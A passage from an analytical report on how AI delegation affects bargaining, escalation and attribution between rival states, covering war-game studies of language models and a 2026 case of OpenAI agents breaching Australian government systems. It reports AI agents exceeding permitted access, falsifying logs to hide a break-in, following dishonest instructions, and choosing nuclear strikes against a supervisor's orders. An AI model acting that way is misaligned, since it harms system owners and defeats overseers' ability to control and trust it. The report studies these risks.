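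If the first side to bind itself gains an advantage, each side has a reason to hurry. Daniel Kokotajlo described this in *The Commitment Races Problem* (2019), a forum post about how advanced AI systems might bargain with each other. A side that takes time to study its rival may discover that the rival has already committed, and will then have to give way. Each side may therefore be tempted to commit before it has learned much. If both sides do this, they may discover too late to change course that their commitments are incompatible.

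In the chicken version of the earlier air-defence example, suppose a country can irrevocably hand its defences to software today, and its neighbour may be about to do the same. With those payoffs, committing is better than holding back if the country thinks there is less than a 25% chance that its neighbour is committing too. If both countries put the chance at 20%, both commit and suffer the worst result.

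Machines could speed up races to commit first, because a government could activate new instructions in seconds instead of spending months moving troops. But few commitments are irrevocable in practice. A government that can switch a system on can usually switch it off, unless it has gone to great lengths to prevent this. That makes automated threats less convincing, but it also gives two governments a chance to back down after they discover they have both committed.

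*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) proposes a way to make a clash less harmful without deciding who should give way. In one of its examples, two countries send delegations to divide the oil in a desert, and each delegation can bring an army or only lawyers. If both bring armies and demand the oil, they fight. The countries could instead agree to send only lawyers, but tell them to bargain exactly as they would have with armies. They would divide the oil the same way, and if the talks failed, they would have a legal dispute instead of a war.

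Neither country could end up worse off, whatever the delegations did. But it would be hard to get the delegations to behave as if war were still possible. A human diplomat who knows that failure now means a lawsuit rather than war might bargain harder. Software might follow the instruction to act as if war were possible more faithfully, but each country would still need to know what instructions the other's software had actually been given.

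### Promises between programs that can read each other

Rendall and colleagues mention that very advanced AI might let countries make binding commitments, which could help them cooperate as well as coerce each other. The clearest theoretical example is Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004). In its model, each player in a game writes a program that chooses on the player's behalf, and each program can read the other's text before choosing.

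Suppose two countries must each decide, only once, whether to send troops into a disputed valley. As in the air-defence prisoner's dilemma, each country gets 0 if both stay out and −4 if both send troops. If only one sends troops, it gets 1 and the other gets −5. If the governments decide for themselves, both will send troops.

Now suppose that each country hands the decision to this program: "Stay out if the other program is identical to this one; otherwise send troops." The two programs match, so both countries stay out and get 0. If one country submits any other program, its rival's program detects the difference and sends troops. The country that switched then gets −4 if it sends troops too, or −5 if it doesn't. Neither country can gain by changing its program, so cooperation is stable even though they will never face the choice again.

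The program is also safe to use. It stays out only if the other country's program is the same and will therefore stay out too, so a country that uses it never gets −5.

Here, a country that changes its program also changes the other country's choice, whereas in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma it could break its promise without affecting what the other does.

This simple version is fragile, because one extra comma would make two otherwise identical programs send troops. *Robust Program Equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) offers a more flexible design. For example, a program could stay out immediately 5% of the time, and otherwise simulate how the other country's program would respond to it and copy the answer. Two such programs always cooperate, even if programmers wrote them differently. The nested simulations end when one of the programs stays out immediately, which takes about 20 steps on average.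 A country that always sent troops against this program would get 1 in 5% of cases and −4 in the rest, for an average of −3.75, much worse than the 0 it would get by cooperating.

Readable programs don't guarantee a good result, since two programs that always send troops are also stable. Tennenholtz showed that almost any outcome, including a very unequal bargain, can be stable if each player gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself. Language models can now write programs for these games, and *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) found that the models produced deceptive strategies as well as cooperative ones.

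States would need to let rivals read programs that they normally keep secret. A rule as short as the one above would reveal little. But a program that decides when to send troops would need to assess what is happening in the valley, and an enemy who read the program could look for ways to fool it. If the program relied on a large neural network, rivals could not predict its behaviour just by reading it. Two countries could still check that they had identical networks, but both copies would have the same flaws.

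They would also need proof that the program shown was the one in use, and that no general could overrule it. If a country could show the cooperative program while secretly sending troops, the countries would be back in the original prisoner's dilemma. Proving which software is running is hard.

The Soviet Union's experience suggests that even a sincere commitment may fail to convince a rival. When it promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first, the United States was sceptical. Podvig says that the Soviet Union had no plan for a first strike on American strategic forces and lacked the ability to carry one out, but that Americans interpreted its new missiles as an attempt to gain that ability.

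### Do people cooperate more through machines?

Experiments offer some evidence that people cooperate more when they instruct a machine in advance. In *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (2019), de Melo, Marsella and Gratch asked participants to choose between their own comfort and the environment, such as when deciding whether to use a car's air conditioning. Participants cooperated more when they programmed a self-driving car than when they made the choice as the driver. The researchers concluded that programming made the immediate selfish reward less prominent, so people thought more about the wider consequences.

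A government might similarly write more restrained rules in peacetime than it would choose during a crisis. But the participants weren't afraid of being attacked if they cooperated, while a defence ministry writing rules for a border system would probably be thinking about that risk.

*Delegation to Artificial Agents Fosters Prosocial Behaviors in the Collective Risk Dilemma* (Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2022) studied groups of six facing a shared danger. Each group had to put enough money into a common fund over ten rounds, or its members faced a high risk of losing whatever they had kept. Groups succeeded more often when participants delegated to simple software agents before the game began. Temptation to hold back halfway through and fear of betrayal did not affect the agents' decisions.

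However, the agents did not make their owners seem more trustworthy. Participants wrongly expected artificial agents to contribute less than people. The game also resembles climate change more than a military rivalry, since everyone gained if the group succeeded. And the researchers prevented anyone from changing an agent after the game had started, but no one can impose that restriction on states.

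People may trust language models even less. In *Adverse Reactions to the Use of Large Language Models in Social Interactions* (2025), Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues had 3,552 people play two-player games that tested fairness, trust and cooperation. Participants trusted and cooperated less when they knew that ChatGPT was deciding for the other player, but not when they were unsure whether they faced a person or ChatGPT. Many were still happy to let ChatGPT decide for them, especially if the other player would not find out.

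This is a bad sign for promises made through machines, which depend on the other side knowing about the machine and finding it reassuring. But the players couldn't inspect ChatGPT's instructions or verify what it would do, so the experiment doesn't test Tennenholtz's idea. Their situation may be closer to what a government would face if a rival announced that AI was now in charge.

Delegation can also make people less honest. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, Nature, 2025) reports 13 studies. In several of them, participants could earn more by misreporting the roll of a die. About 95% were honest when they reported it themselves. When they gave a machine explicit rules to follow, about 75% were honest. When they could only set a general goal, somewhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit, 12–16% chose full honesty.

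The participants may have found it easier to ask for profit than to write an instruction to lie. Officials could hide behind vague goals in the same way, for example by telling a system to "secure the border" without saying whether it may break an agreement to do so. The comparison is limited because lying about a die roll doesn't risk a war, and officials answer to superiors. Still, vague goals would be harder for a rival to check than explicit rules.

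Köbis and colleagues also compared how people and language models responded to instructions to cheat, and found the models far more likely to carry out fully dishonest ones. Adding safeguards usually reduced this compliance but did not eliminate it. Replacing an officer who might refuse orders with a machine this obedient makes a threat to launch more believable, but it also makes a promise less believable, because the officer might have refused an order to break it.

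## What happens when the automated systems of rival states face each other?

Two rival countries' automated systems can start a fight that neither country wanted, even if both systems work as designed. Because each system responds to the other, they may escalate from a routine encounter to an exchange of missiles before anyone can intervene. Writers on military AI call this a "flash war," after stock-market events like the flash crash of 2010.

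Nobody has observed a flash war. The evidence comes from hypothetical cases, war games, and experiments in which language models play national leaders.

### Two minutes at sea

Suppose warships from two hostile countries patrol either side of a disputed line at sea, 14 kilometres apart. The northern ship turns slightly towards the line to avoid a fishing boat. Everything after that follows from rules that each navy wrote for its own protection. (The rules and timings are invented.)

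| Time | What happens | The rule behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | A southern drone, 8 km from the northern ship, flies towards it | Inspect any ship that turns towards the line |
| 60 seconds | The northern ship jams the drone, now 5 km away | Jam any unidentified drone within 5 km |
| 62 seconds | The southern ship switches on the radar that guides its missiles | Prepare for an attack if someone starts jamming |
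| 65 seconds | The northern ship fires a missile at the radar | Fire first if a missile launch seems close |
| 67 seconds | The southern ship fires back | Return fire before the missile arrives |
| 106–108 seconds | The missiles reach both ships | |

Each rule is defensible, and a navy that tested its own ship's software might find nothing wrong. But the first shot comes five seconds after the jamming starts, so an officer who needs thirty seconds to understand the situation cannot prevent it.

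A human check would help most just before that first shot. Suppose the northern ship's software can shoot down incoming missiles by itself but needs an officer's approval to fire at another ship. The officer could see that the southern ship had not fired, and might realise that it was reacting to the jamming. If the southern ship did fire, a missile travelling at the speed of sound would take about 41 seconds to arrive, and the northern ship's automatic defences could still try to stop it. Those defences might fail, so waiting for approval carries some risk.

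Checking the jamming would be less risky, because the drone is flying at 50 metres per second and needs another 100 seconds to reach the ship. In that time, an officer could study the jamming or radio the other captain. Once the northern missile is in the air, though, a delay on the southern ship can prevent only the return fire.

The clash happens only because both ships react automatically, so either navy could have prevented it alone. This is one way an accident can be much more likely when both countries delegate than when only one does, as in the game of chicken between two air defences.

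The navy that adds a delay risks losing a ship if the attack is real. It can accept that risk more easily if the rest of its fleet could still respond. Similarly, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that, with nuclear weapons, AI's effect on stability will fundamentally depend on second-strike capabilities, meaning forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. A government with such forces loses less if it waits and the attack turns out to be real.

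"Flash war" probably overstates what the software could do by itself. The two ships would soon run out of missiles or targets, and people would still have to order a wider war. But they would be deciding after sailors on both sides had died, possibly with no clear account of who started the fight.

### Nobody can halt both sides

A financial exchange can interrupt a crash, as the Chicago Mercantile Exchange did in 2010, because all the trades in its market go through its computers. No organisation has that power over the armed forces of two rival states. The UN Security Council can demand a ceasefire, but any of its five permanent members can veto the demand, and the council cannot switch off either side's missiles. Hotlines and agreed rules for incidents can help governments contain a clash, but a phone call is too slow to stop one that lasts two minutes.

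The two navies could write delays into their own software in advance. During the clash, however, each could stop only its own ship, and a captain who did so would be relying on the enemy to stop too. A mistaken missile strike also can't be undone, whereas exchanges were able to cancel trades after the flash crash.

### War games with human players

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at the American research institute RAND, reports an early war game on the subject. The players fought a conventional conflict with forces that included AI and autonomous systems, and could choose different autonomous settings for those systems.

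The speed of the systems led to inadvertent escalation, in which one side's deliberate action provokes the other more than intended. Players also changed the autonomy settings to signal their resolve, much like the strategic delegation described in the previous section. This is dangerous because a setting that makes a threat more convincing may also remove the person who could call it off. The researchers concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate.

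RAND describes the work as exploratory. The game showed that speed could cause escalation, but one game can't show how often it would.

In early 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) ran a more controlled test, described in its *Algorithmic Stability*. The test consisted of two exercises with 29 players, all with at least ten years' experience in national security. The players led one nuclear-armed state in a crisis with another, and the organisers had scripted the rival's moves to become steadily more aggressive. One group received an estimate of the rival's AI capabilities, while the other learned only that those capabilities were unknown.

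In the first round, each player picked three responses from a list of 24. The groups' choices showed no statistically significant difference, and over 60% of players in each group combined several kinds of response, such as diplomacy and economic pressure. CSIS takes this as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory.

That conclusion is too strong. With about 15 people in each group, the exercise could probably have detected only a very large difference. People made all the decisions and had time to discuss them. The exercise tested whether uncertainty about a rival's AI makes people more aggressive, not what two automated systems would do to each other.

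CSIS also gives a more general reason to doubt flash wars. Wars are so rare that a model trained on past events should usually rate a less alarming explanation as more likely for, say, extra surveillance flights. This is a good argument about systems that estimate the chance of war, but it is less reassuring about the northern ship, which made no such estimate and fired because a radar came on.

### Language models as national leaders

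In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had language models play eight invented nations over 14 simulated days. They tested five models, and in each simulation a single model played all eight nations, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack.

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that all five of the language models tested escalated, without any predictable pattern. GPT-4-Base escalated most. It was also the only one trained without reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer. These models are long out of date, but other researchers have built on the experiment's design. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes similar findings from 2025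 for 12 newer models, including nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash compete in games as the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

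On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action. Both sides acted at the same time. The action did not have to match the announcement, so a model could bluff. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Any nuclear-level action, even a signal, had a 5–15% chance of an accident that made it more severe, and only the side that took the action knew the escalation was unintended.

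The models never chose any of the eight options that Payne classed as de-escalation, which ranged from a symbolic concession to surrender, so he reports that no model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal. But they chose "Return to Start Line," in which all forces go back to their positions before the crisis, 45 times (about 7% of decisions). Payne counts this as the status quo, though a government that saw its rival pull back all its forces would probably call it a withdrawal.

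Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. No model told its rival that an escalation had been unintended, although the instructions suggested considering it. The models also interpreted their rivals' accidents as deliberate. This is worrying because automated systems might have to stop a clash neither side intended, though a country could require its system to disclose accidents.

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was usually restrained and lost all four games against other models. When it faced a deadline, it won six of eight, and in every game it reached the threshold that Payne labels "tactical use" of nuclear weapons. A short test in calm conditions could therefore miss how a system behaves when it is about to lose.

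The danger may also depend on which systems meet. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while two copies of Claude used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and their game ended by the seventh. Each result comes from a single game, and the scenarios differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### What the 95% figure counts

Panda and Reddie (2026) observe in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that recent experiments of this kind have produced alarming headlines. Many of the headlines about Payne's study featured the figure 95%. King's College London's was *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), whereas Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* reports that the models used nuclear weapons in 95% of games.

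Payne's paper reports that in 20 of the 21 games, both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons. It also reports that at least one side reached the "tactical use" threshold in 20 games. These claims can both be true. The exception to the second must be GPT-5.2's game against itself, since neither side reached that threshold.

However, "tactical use" includes every action above the threshold, and two of those are only threats. In one, a side targets major cities and demands surrender. In the other, it prepares a strategic strike and gives a last warning. A game could therefore count towards the 95% even if nobody fired a nuclear weapon.

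Payne mentions three occasions when a side made such a threat before either had used a nuclear weapon. If these were in separate games and neither side used one later, the models used nuclear weapons in 17 of the 21 games, or 81%. The press version is therefore somewhat uncertain, but nuclear use was still common. Full-scale nuclear war was much rarer, occurring three times. In two of those cases, an accident escalated a less extreme choice.

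### Did the game reward escalation?

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game, so conceding brought a model closer to losing. Full-scale nuclear war ended the game in mutual destruction only if both sides chose it on the same turn.

The scenarios also encouraged escalation. One included a warning that allies would defect if the model appeared weak. Another described an imminent nuclear attack and included the line "Failure to act preemptively means certain destruction." A model that escalated after reading this may simply have been following its instructions.

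A person might have done the same, but Payne had no human players for comparison. People have escalated in other games. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) describes Proud Prophet, an American war game of 1983 that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange and shocked its participants. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) directly compared models with national-security experts in a simulated US–China crisis without nuclear options. They found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts, but those models are now old too.

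*The Prompt War* (2025) raises a different objection, that escalation in games with many turns follows such complex patterns that its causes are hard to isolate. It instead gives a model one description of a crisis and changes specific details, such as whether 65% or 25% of the public supports intervention. Payne accepts that 21 games are too few to establish all his findings firmly, and that he can't fully separate the effect of deadlines from the effect of the scenarios that contained them.

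The study's rules are artificial, but a defence ministry would create much the same incentive if it told a system to hold territory and gave it no reason to value peace. Still, the results are better evidence of what models do under such instructions than of how aggressive they are in general.

### Making a model less aggressive

Elbaum and Panter adapted the experiment by Rivera and colleagues to see whether simple changes could reduce escalation. They used one small model, Mistral-7B, which had little safety training, and ran each version ten times. Scores for actions ranged from −2, for steps such as peace talks, to 60, for nuclear escalation.

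One change lowered the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are. The others added short instructions or background to the prompt.

| Version | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 1 | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Short summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
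| Instruction to balance objectives against risk | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The original version produced an average of 0.08 nuclear actions per nation in each run, or about six across all eight nations and ten runs. The version with the instruction to consider de-escalation produced none. Tension still rose over the 14 days, but the average score on the last day was 6.5, compared with 11.1 in the original.

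Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict the use of language models in national security are premature. Their results do suggest that some of the alarming behaviour in earlier experiments came from careless settings. But they tested only one model, and they didn't measure whether the nations achieved their goals. A country might drop a calming instruction that made its system worse at defending the country.

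All eight nations also received the same instruction. The experiment therefore shows what might happen if every country restrained its system, which countries find hard to achieve. A country that restrained only its own system might fare more like GPT-5.2 in Payne's games without deadlines, where more aggressive opponents took advantage of its restraint.

### Asking the same question five times

The largest of these studies tested single decisions instead of running a long game. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, published in August 2026, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the country in charge and the wording, and gave each prompt to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

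In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat of conventional or nuclear force, or the use of either. The share of answers that chose a nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. No model recommended using nuclear force in as many as 2% of its answers, and Claude never recommended it.

This seems much calmer than Payne's result, but a long crisis gives a model more chances to choose a nuclear attack. Suppose each of two systems has a 2% chance of doing so every time it decides. Over 15 turns, they make 30 decisions, and the chance of at least one nuclear attack is about 45%. Real decisions aren't independent, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that a low rate in single questions is weak evidence that two systems are safe when they keep responding to each other.

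The answers also varied between runs. All five agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. Models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time on average when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that this difference isn't necessarily bias, because countries have different nuclear policies.

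Telling the models that the state's survival was at stake, and raising a strategic nuclear strike as an option, significantly increased the share of nuclear answers for three of the eight, by at most 8.3 percentage points. GPT-5.2 changed much more under a deadline in Payne's game, perhaps because it would actually lose that game if it waited.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the same crisis history and asked for one decision. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models had refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use, but all nine took part when Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game.

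Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison either, so their study can't show whether 8% or 23% is an unusually high rate of choosing a nuclear option. The models they tested are also no longer the newest. The inconsistency is harder to excuse, because a government would want to know why its system recommended a nuclear threat and then, hours later, diplomacy.

### Advice is different from command

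Most of these experiments let a model act as a national leader or choose a course of action. Governments have shown little interest in giving language models that role. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told Axios, but he added that militaries already use language models to advise human strategists.

A person can reject bad advice. The West Point cadets rarely made a mistake because they followed the AI, and the Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare* were reluctant to follow AI advice at all. None of the escalation studies measured how often a human leader would have accepted the model's recommendation, so they probably exaggerate the danger from a system that only advises.

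Advice can still influence a crisis if it determines which options a leader sees. Jensen and colleagues worry that systems that readily suggest nuclear threats could make such threats seem normal. Their results also suggest a simple precaution, though staff in a hurry might skip it. Asking the same question five times, with the options in a different order each time, would often reveal that the model's answers are inconsistent.

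If officials on both sides of a crisis approved their AI systems' recommendations without much thought, there would be little practical difference between systems that advise and systems that command. The two systems would in effect be responding to each other, with tired officials approving each step. This would be slower than the clash at sea, but the officials might not notice that both systems' recommendations were leading them towards the same fight.

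### Could AI calm a crisis?

Governments sometimes escalate because they misunderstand what the other side is doing. CSIS argues that AI could reduce this uncertainty by processing more information, and that people who warn about escalation often overlook this benefit.

Early warning is perhaps the clearest example. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) notes that AI could analyse data from many sensors and give leaders more time to decide. But AI could also raise a false alarm. In September 1983, a Soviet system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged this to be a mistake, partly because he expected a real first strike to be much larger.

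Better software might have prevented that alarm. But there has never been a nuclear missile attack for a system to learn from, so its designers would have to rely on simulations and false alarms. The extra time would also help only if leaders used it to check the warning. Armed forces that compete over speed may instead use that time to strike sooner.

AI could also help before a crisis begins. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay argues that Payne's games offer limited insight into real escalation. He ran hundreds of simulations of more specific conflicts, including a war over Taiwan in 2030, and gave the model material on military doctrine and past crises. Nuclear use usually stayed limited, and most conflicts ended in a stalemate, a pause or bargaining. Keay thinks such simulations could show leaders where a conflict might get out of control.

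His results matched those of exercises with people, which is encouraging, but this may be partly because he also gave the model insights from war games.

Payne's games offer mixed evidence on whether better understanding leads to restraint. In one, Claude recognised that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for an attack and de-escalated. In another, it described a dangerous spiral and then escalated sharply to avoid looking weak. Gemini once noted that GPT-5.2's repeated empty threats might conceal a real strike, but still expected GPT-5.2 to stop at a threat.

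Accurate information could even encourage aggression. In the games without deadlines, GPT-5.2's opponents learned to predict its restraint and exploited it. Better information may therefore calm two governments in an assurance game but embolden one of them in a game of chicken.

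## How can a government tell an AI accident from an attack?

Governments judge a rival's intentions partly by what its people do. If soldiers cross a border and open fire, somebody probably wanted them to. An AI system's actions are weaker evidence of intent, because the system may do something nobody ordered or expected.

If a rival's AI system causes harm, the rival government may have ordered the harm, known about the danger and let it happen, or been as surprised as the victim. The victim has to guess which, and treating an accident as an attack may start a conflict over a software error, while accepting every claim of an accident encourages rivals to disguise their attacks as accidents.

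CNAS points out that governments have never been certain whether a rival's troops were following their leaders' wishes. But investigators can question a soldier who fired without orders, and a court can punish him. An AI system's records may be more complete than a soldier's memory, but the country that holds them could alter them before sharing them.

### The Medicare incident

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and opened files that were not public. OpenAI was using the agent, an unreleased model, in an internal exercise. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents released to the Australian parliament. (It dates the breach to 19 June, because it was already the next morning in Australia.)

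OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of past training and test runs. The company told Australia on 10 September by emailing a public address for security tips. The responsible agency did not notice the email until the following afternoon, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October and called the breaches accidental, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed Australia might never have discovered the Medicare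 breach without the email.

OpenAI's agents accessed at least five Australian government websites. Earlier in the year, a swarm of them took over a German wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it, although unnamed employees said they had known for weeks (Nolan, 2026). By 26 September, the company had warned more than 100 organisations about unintended activity by its agents (TechSpot, *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*, 2026).

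Some of the usual signs of intent may mislead investigators. VOA reports that in July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. There is no public evidence that anyone told the agents to hide it, though investigators would normally take a cover-up as a sign that someone knew they were doing wrong.

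It can also be hard to tell whose agent was involved. Transluce, a research group that investigated agents on American government websites, could not clearly attribute some of the activity to OpenAI, according to Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up*.

### If the countries had been rivals

Australia and the United States are close allies, and the public dispute has been between Australia and OpenAI rather than between the two governments. Suppose instead that a Chinese company's agent had broken into an American health database on the same day, and American officials had found out in July.

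The Chinese company would not yet have known. If Beijing had asked, the company might have honestly denied everything, and Beijing might have passed the denial on to Washington. When the company discovered the truth in August, correcting the denial would have looked like admitting it had been a lie.

American officials would also have had less reason to trust a Chinese company's evidence. OpenAI offered to brief the Australian agency and sent an executive to answer questions in Sydney. A Chinese company could have made the same offer, but American officials would probably have suspected that the Chinese government had chosen what to show. The Chinese government might also have told the company to say nothing, to avoid revealing what its models could do.

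A similar dispute arose in early 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. China said it was a civilian weather balloon that the wind had blown off course. The United States said it was a spy balloon and shot it down. American officials later told reporters that the wind may have blown it off course. Both governments could have been partly right, because a spy balloon can stray by accident.

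There was time to investigate the balloon and the Medicare breach. If the agent had entered a power grid's control system during a military crisis, the victim might have had only minutes to decide whether an attack had begun.

### When a warning is believable

A quick warning from a rival can help show that an incident was an accident. In an invented example, the rival's AI agents break into a country's networks 100 times, 80 by accident and 20 on orders. The rival warns the victim of 60% of the accidents but only 10% of the deliberate break-ins, because a warning would expose the operation.

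The victim then receives 50 warnings, 48 about accidents and 2 about deliberate break-ins. A warning therefore lowers the chance that a break-in was deliberate from 20% to 4%. If the victim discovers a break-in without a warning, the chance rises to 36%, because 18 of the 50 such break-ins are deliberate.

A warning is evidence of an accident only if the rival is less willing to report deliberate break-ins than accidental ones. If victims treated every warning as proof of innocence, the rival might start to report 60% of its deliberate break-ins, the same share as its accidental ones. The chance that a break-in was deliberate would then be 20% with or without a warning, so the warning would be worthless as evidence.

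An early warning is better evidence of an accident than a late one, because a spy who reports a break-in is likely to lose access when the victim closes the gap. After twelve weeks, as in the Medicare case, a spy might already have copied everything of value. OpenAI's email is therefore weaker evidence of an accident than a message in June would have been, but it is still some evidence, because Australia had not noticed the breach. A saboteur who reports an attack after the damage is done loses even less than a spy would.

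### What international law says

Under international law, a state can be responsible for an act it did not intend, but it usually isn't responsible for what private companies do. The UN's International Law Commission set out the main rules in 2001. They are not a treaty, but courts often rely on them.

Under these rules, a state is responsible for a company's act if the company was following the state's instructions or was under its direction or control. It is also responsible if the company was exercising governmental powers, or if the state later adopts the act as its own. Nothing publicly known about the Medicare breach fits any of these conditions, so the United States was probably not responsible for it.

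Courts disagree about how much control a government must have over a group to be responsible for its actions. In 1986, in a case about American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) required "effective control" of the rebels' operations. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 1999 that "overall control" of an organised armed group was enough, but the ICJ kept its stricter test in 2007. If a government pays and equips a company that runs hacking agents but lets the company choose the targets, the government would probably not be responsible under the ICJ's test. It might be responsible if a court extended the tribunal's looser test to companies.

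A state is responsible for its armed forces even when they disobey orders. It would probably also be responsible for an AI system that its army operates, but lawyers disagree about why. The rule on disobedience covers people and institutions that exceed their authority, and software is arguably neither. A simpler argument is that the system is a weapon, and the state is responsible because its army chose to use it.

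Contractors are a harder case. If a government asks a company to research a rival's health spending and the company's agent breaks into a database to find the answer, the state's responsibility under the Commission's commentary depends on whether the break-in was really incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. The commentary adds that a state that gives a contractor lawful instructions does not generally accept the risk that the contractor will carry them out unlawfully, which gives officials another reason to set vague goals.

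Even if a state isn't responsible for an act, it may be responsible for failing to prevent it or warn others. In 1949 the ICJ held Albania responsible for damage that mines in its waters had done to British warships. The court did not establish who had laid the mines, but it found that Albania must have known about them and had given no warning. France and Germany consider a similar duty binding in cyberspace, but Britain said in 2021 that states had not yet done enough to establish it as binding. The duty also depends on what the state knows, so it would be little help while even the company did not know what its agent had done.

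A state may use force to defend itself against an armed attack, but lawyers disagree about whether an accident can count as one. In a 2003 case between Iran and the United States, the International Court of Justice considered a missile that had hit an American-flagged tanker. The court said that if the missile was fired from more than 100 kilometres away, as the United States alleged, it could not have been aimed at that particular ship, only programmed to hit something in the area. Some lawyers infer from this that an armed attack requires intent. Others think that only scale and effects matter, which would let a country defend itself against a malfunctioning drone swarm without first working out what anyone had intended.

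The law on space accidents avoids some of these questions. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a space object must pay for any damage the object causes on the ground, even if no one was at fault. The state is also liable for private launches from its territory. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid C$3 million, about half of what Canada had claimed.

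A similar rule for AI would make claiming an accident less useful, because the state would have to pay either way. It would also give governments a reason to supervise their companies. But the victim would still have to judge whether another attack was coming and prove whose agent did the damage, which is usually harder than identifying a satellite.

### Rules for ships, and for machines

American and Soviet warships often harassed each other at close range in the 1960s. A captain who saw guns turn towards his ship could not be sure whether it was a drill, a bluff or the start of an attack. The two countries reduced this uncertainty with the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which restricted how their ships and aircraft behaved but did not limit their weapons.

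The agreement banned simulated attacks, such as aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. Ships had to signal their manoeuvres, and those following the other navy's ships had to keep a safe distance. Each country also gave notice of planned activities that could endanger ships or aircraft. The navies exchanged information about incidents through their naval attachés and met every year to review how the agreement was working.

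These rules made behaviour easier to interpret, because when captains rarely aim their guns at each other, one who does is more likely to intend a threat. The private meetings also let naval officers settle complaints before politicians felt they had to respond in public. *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (Lynn-Jones, 1985) credits the agreement with helping to prevent serious incidents. But it could not prevent deliberate confrontations, such as the one in 1988 when Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the two governments disagreed about whether the Americans had a right to be there.

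Horowitz and Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in their 2021 paper for CNAS. It would set rules for how autonomous systems behave when they meet, especially at sea and in the air. Countries could also tell each other about deployments in disputed areas and set up a hotline for incidents. A rival can see whether a drone keeps its distance even if it can't see the drone's code, so it could complain about a violation without having to prove what caused it.

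One possible rule would let an autonomous system fire only after someone has fired at it. This would have prevented the imagined clash between two warships in the previous section, but a ship that lets the enemy shoot first may be sunk. Horowitz and Scharre recall that submarines in the First World War could not follow the old rules for attacking merchant ships without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack, and the result was unrestricted submarine warfare.

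They also suggest marking autonomous systems with lights, paint or radio signals, but they warn that countries would need strong incentives to mark them truthfully. For example, a country could mark a remotely piloted drone as autonomous and blame the software for an attack by its pilot. Countries could also keep autonomous systems out of certain areas. Agreement would be hardest to reach in disputed areas, where it is needed most, because a country may fear that staying out weakens its claim.

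The United States and China already have agreements from 1998 and 2014 on encounters between their forces at sea and in the air, but incidents have continued. Rules for visible behaviour would also have done little about the Medicare breach, because nobody in Australia saw the agent.

### The US–China incident channel

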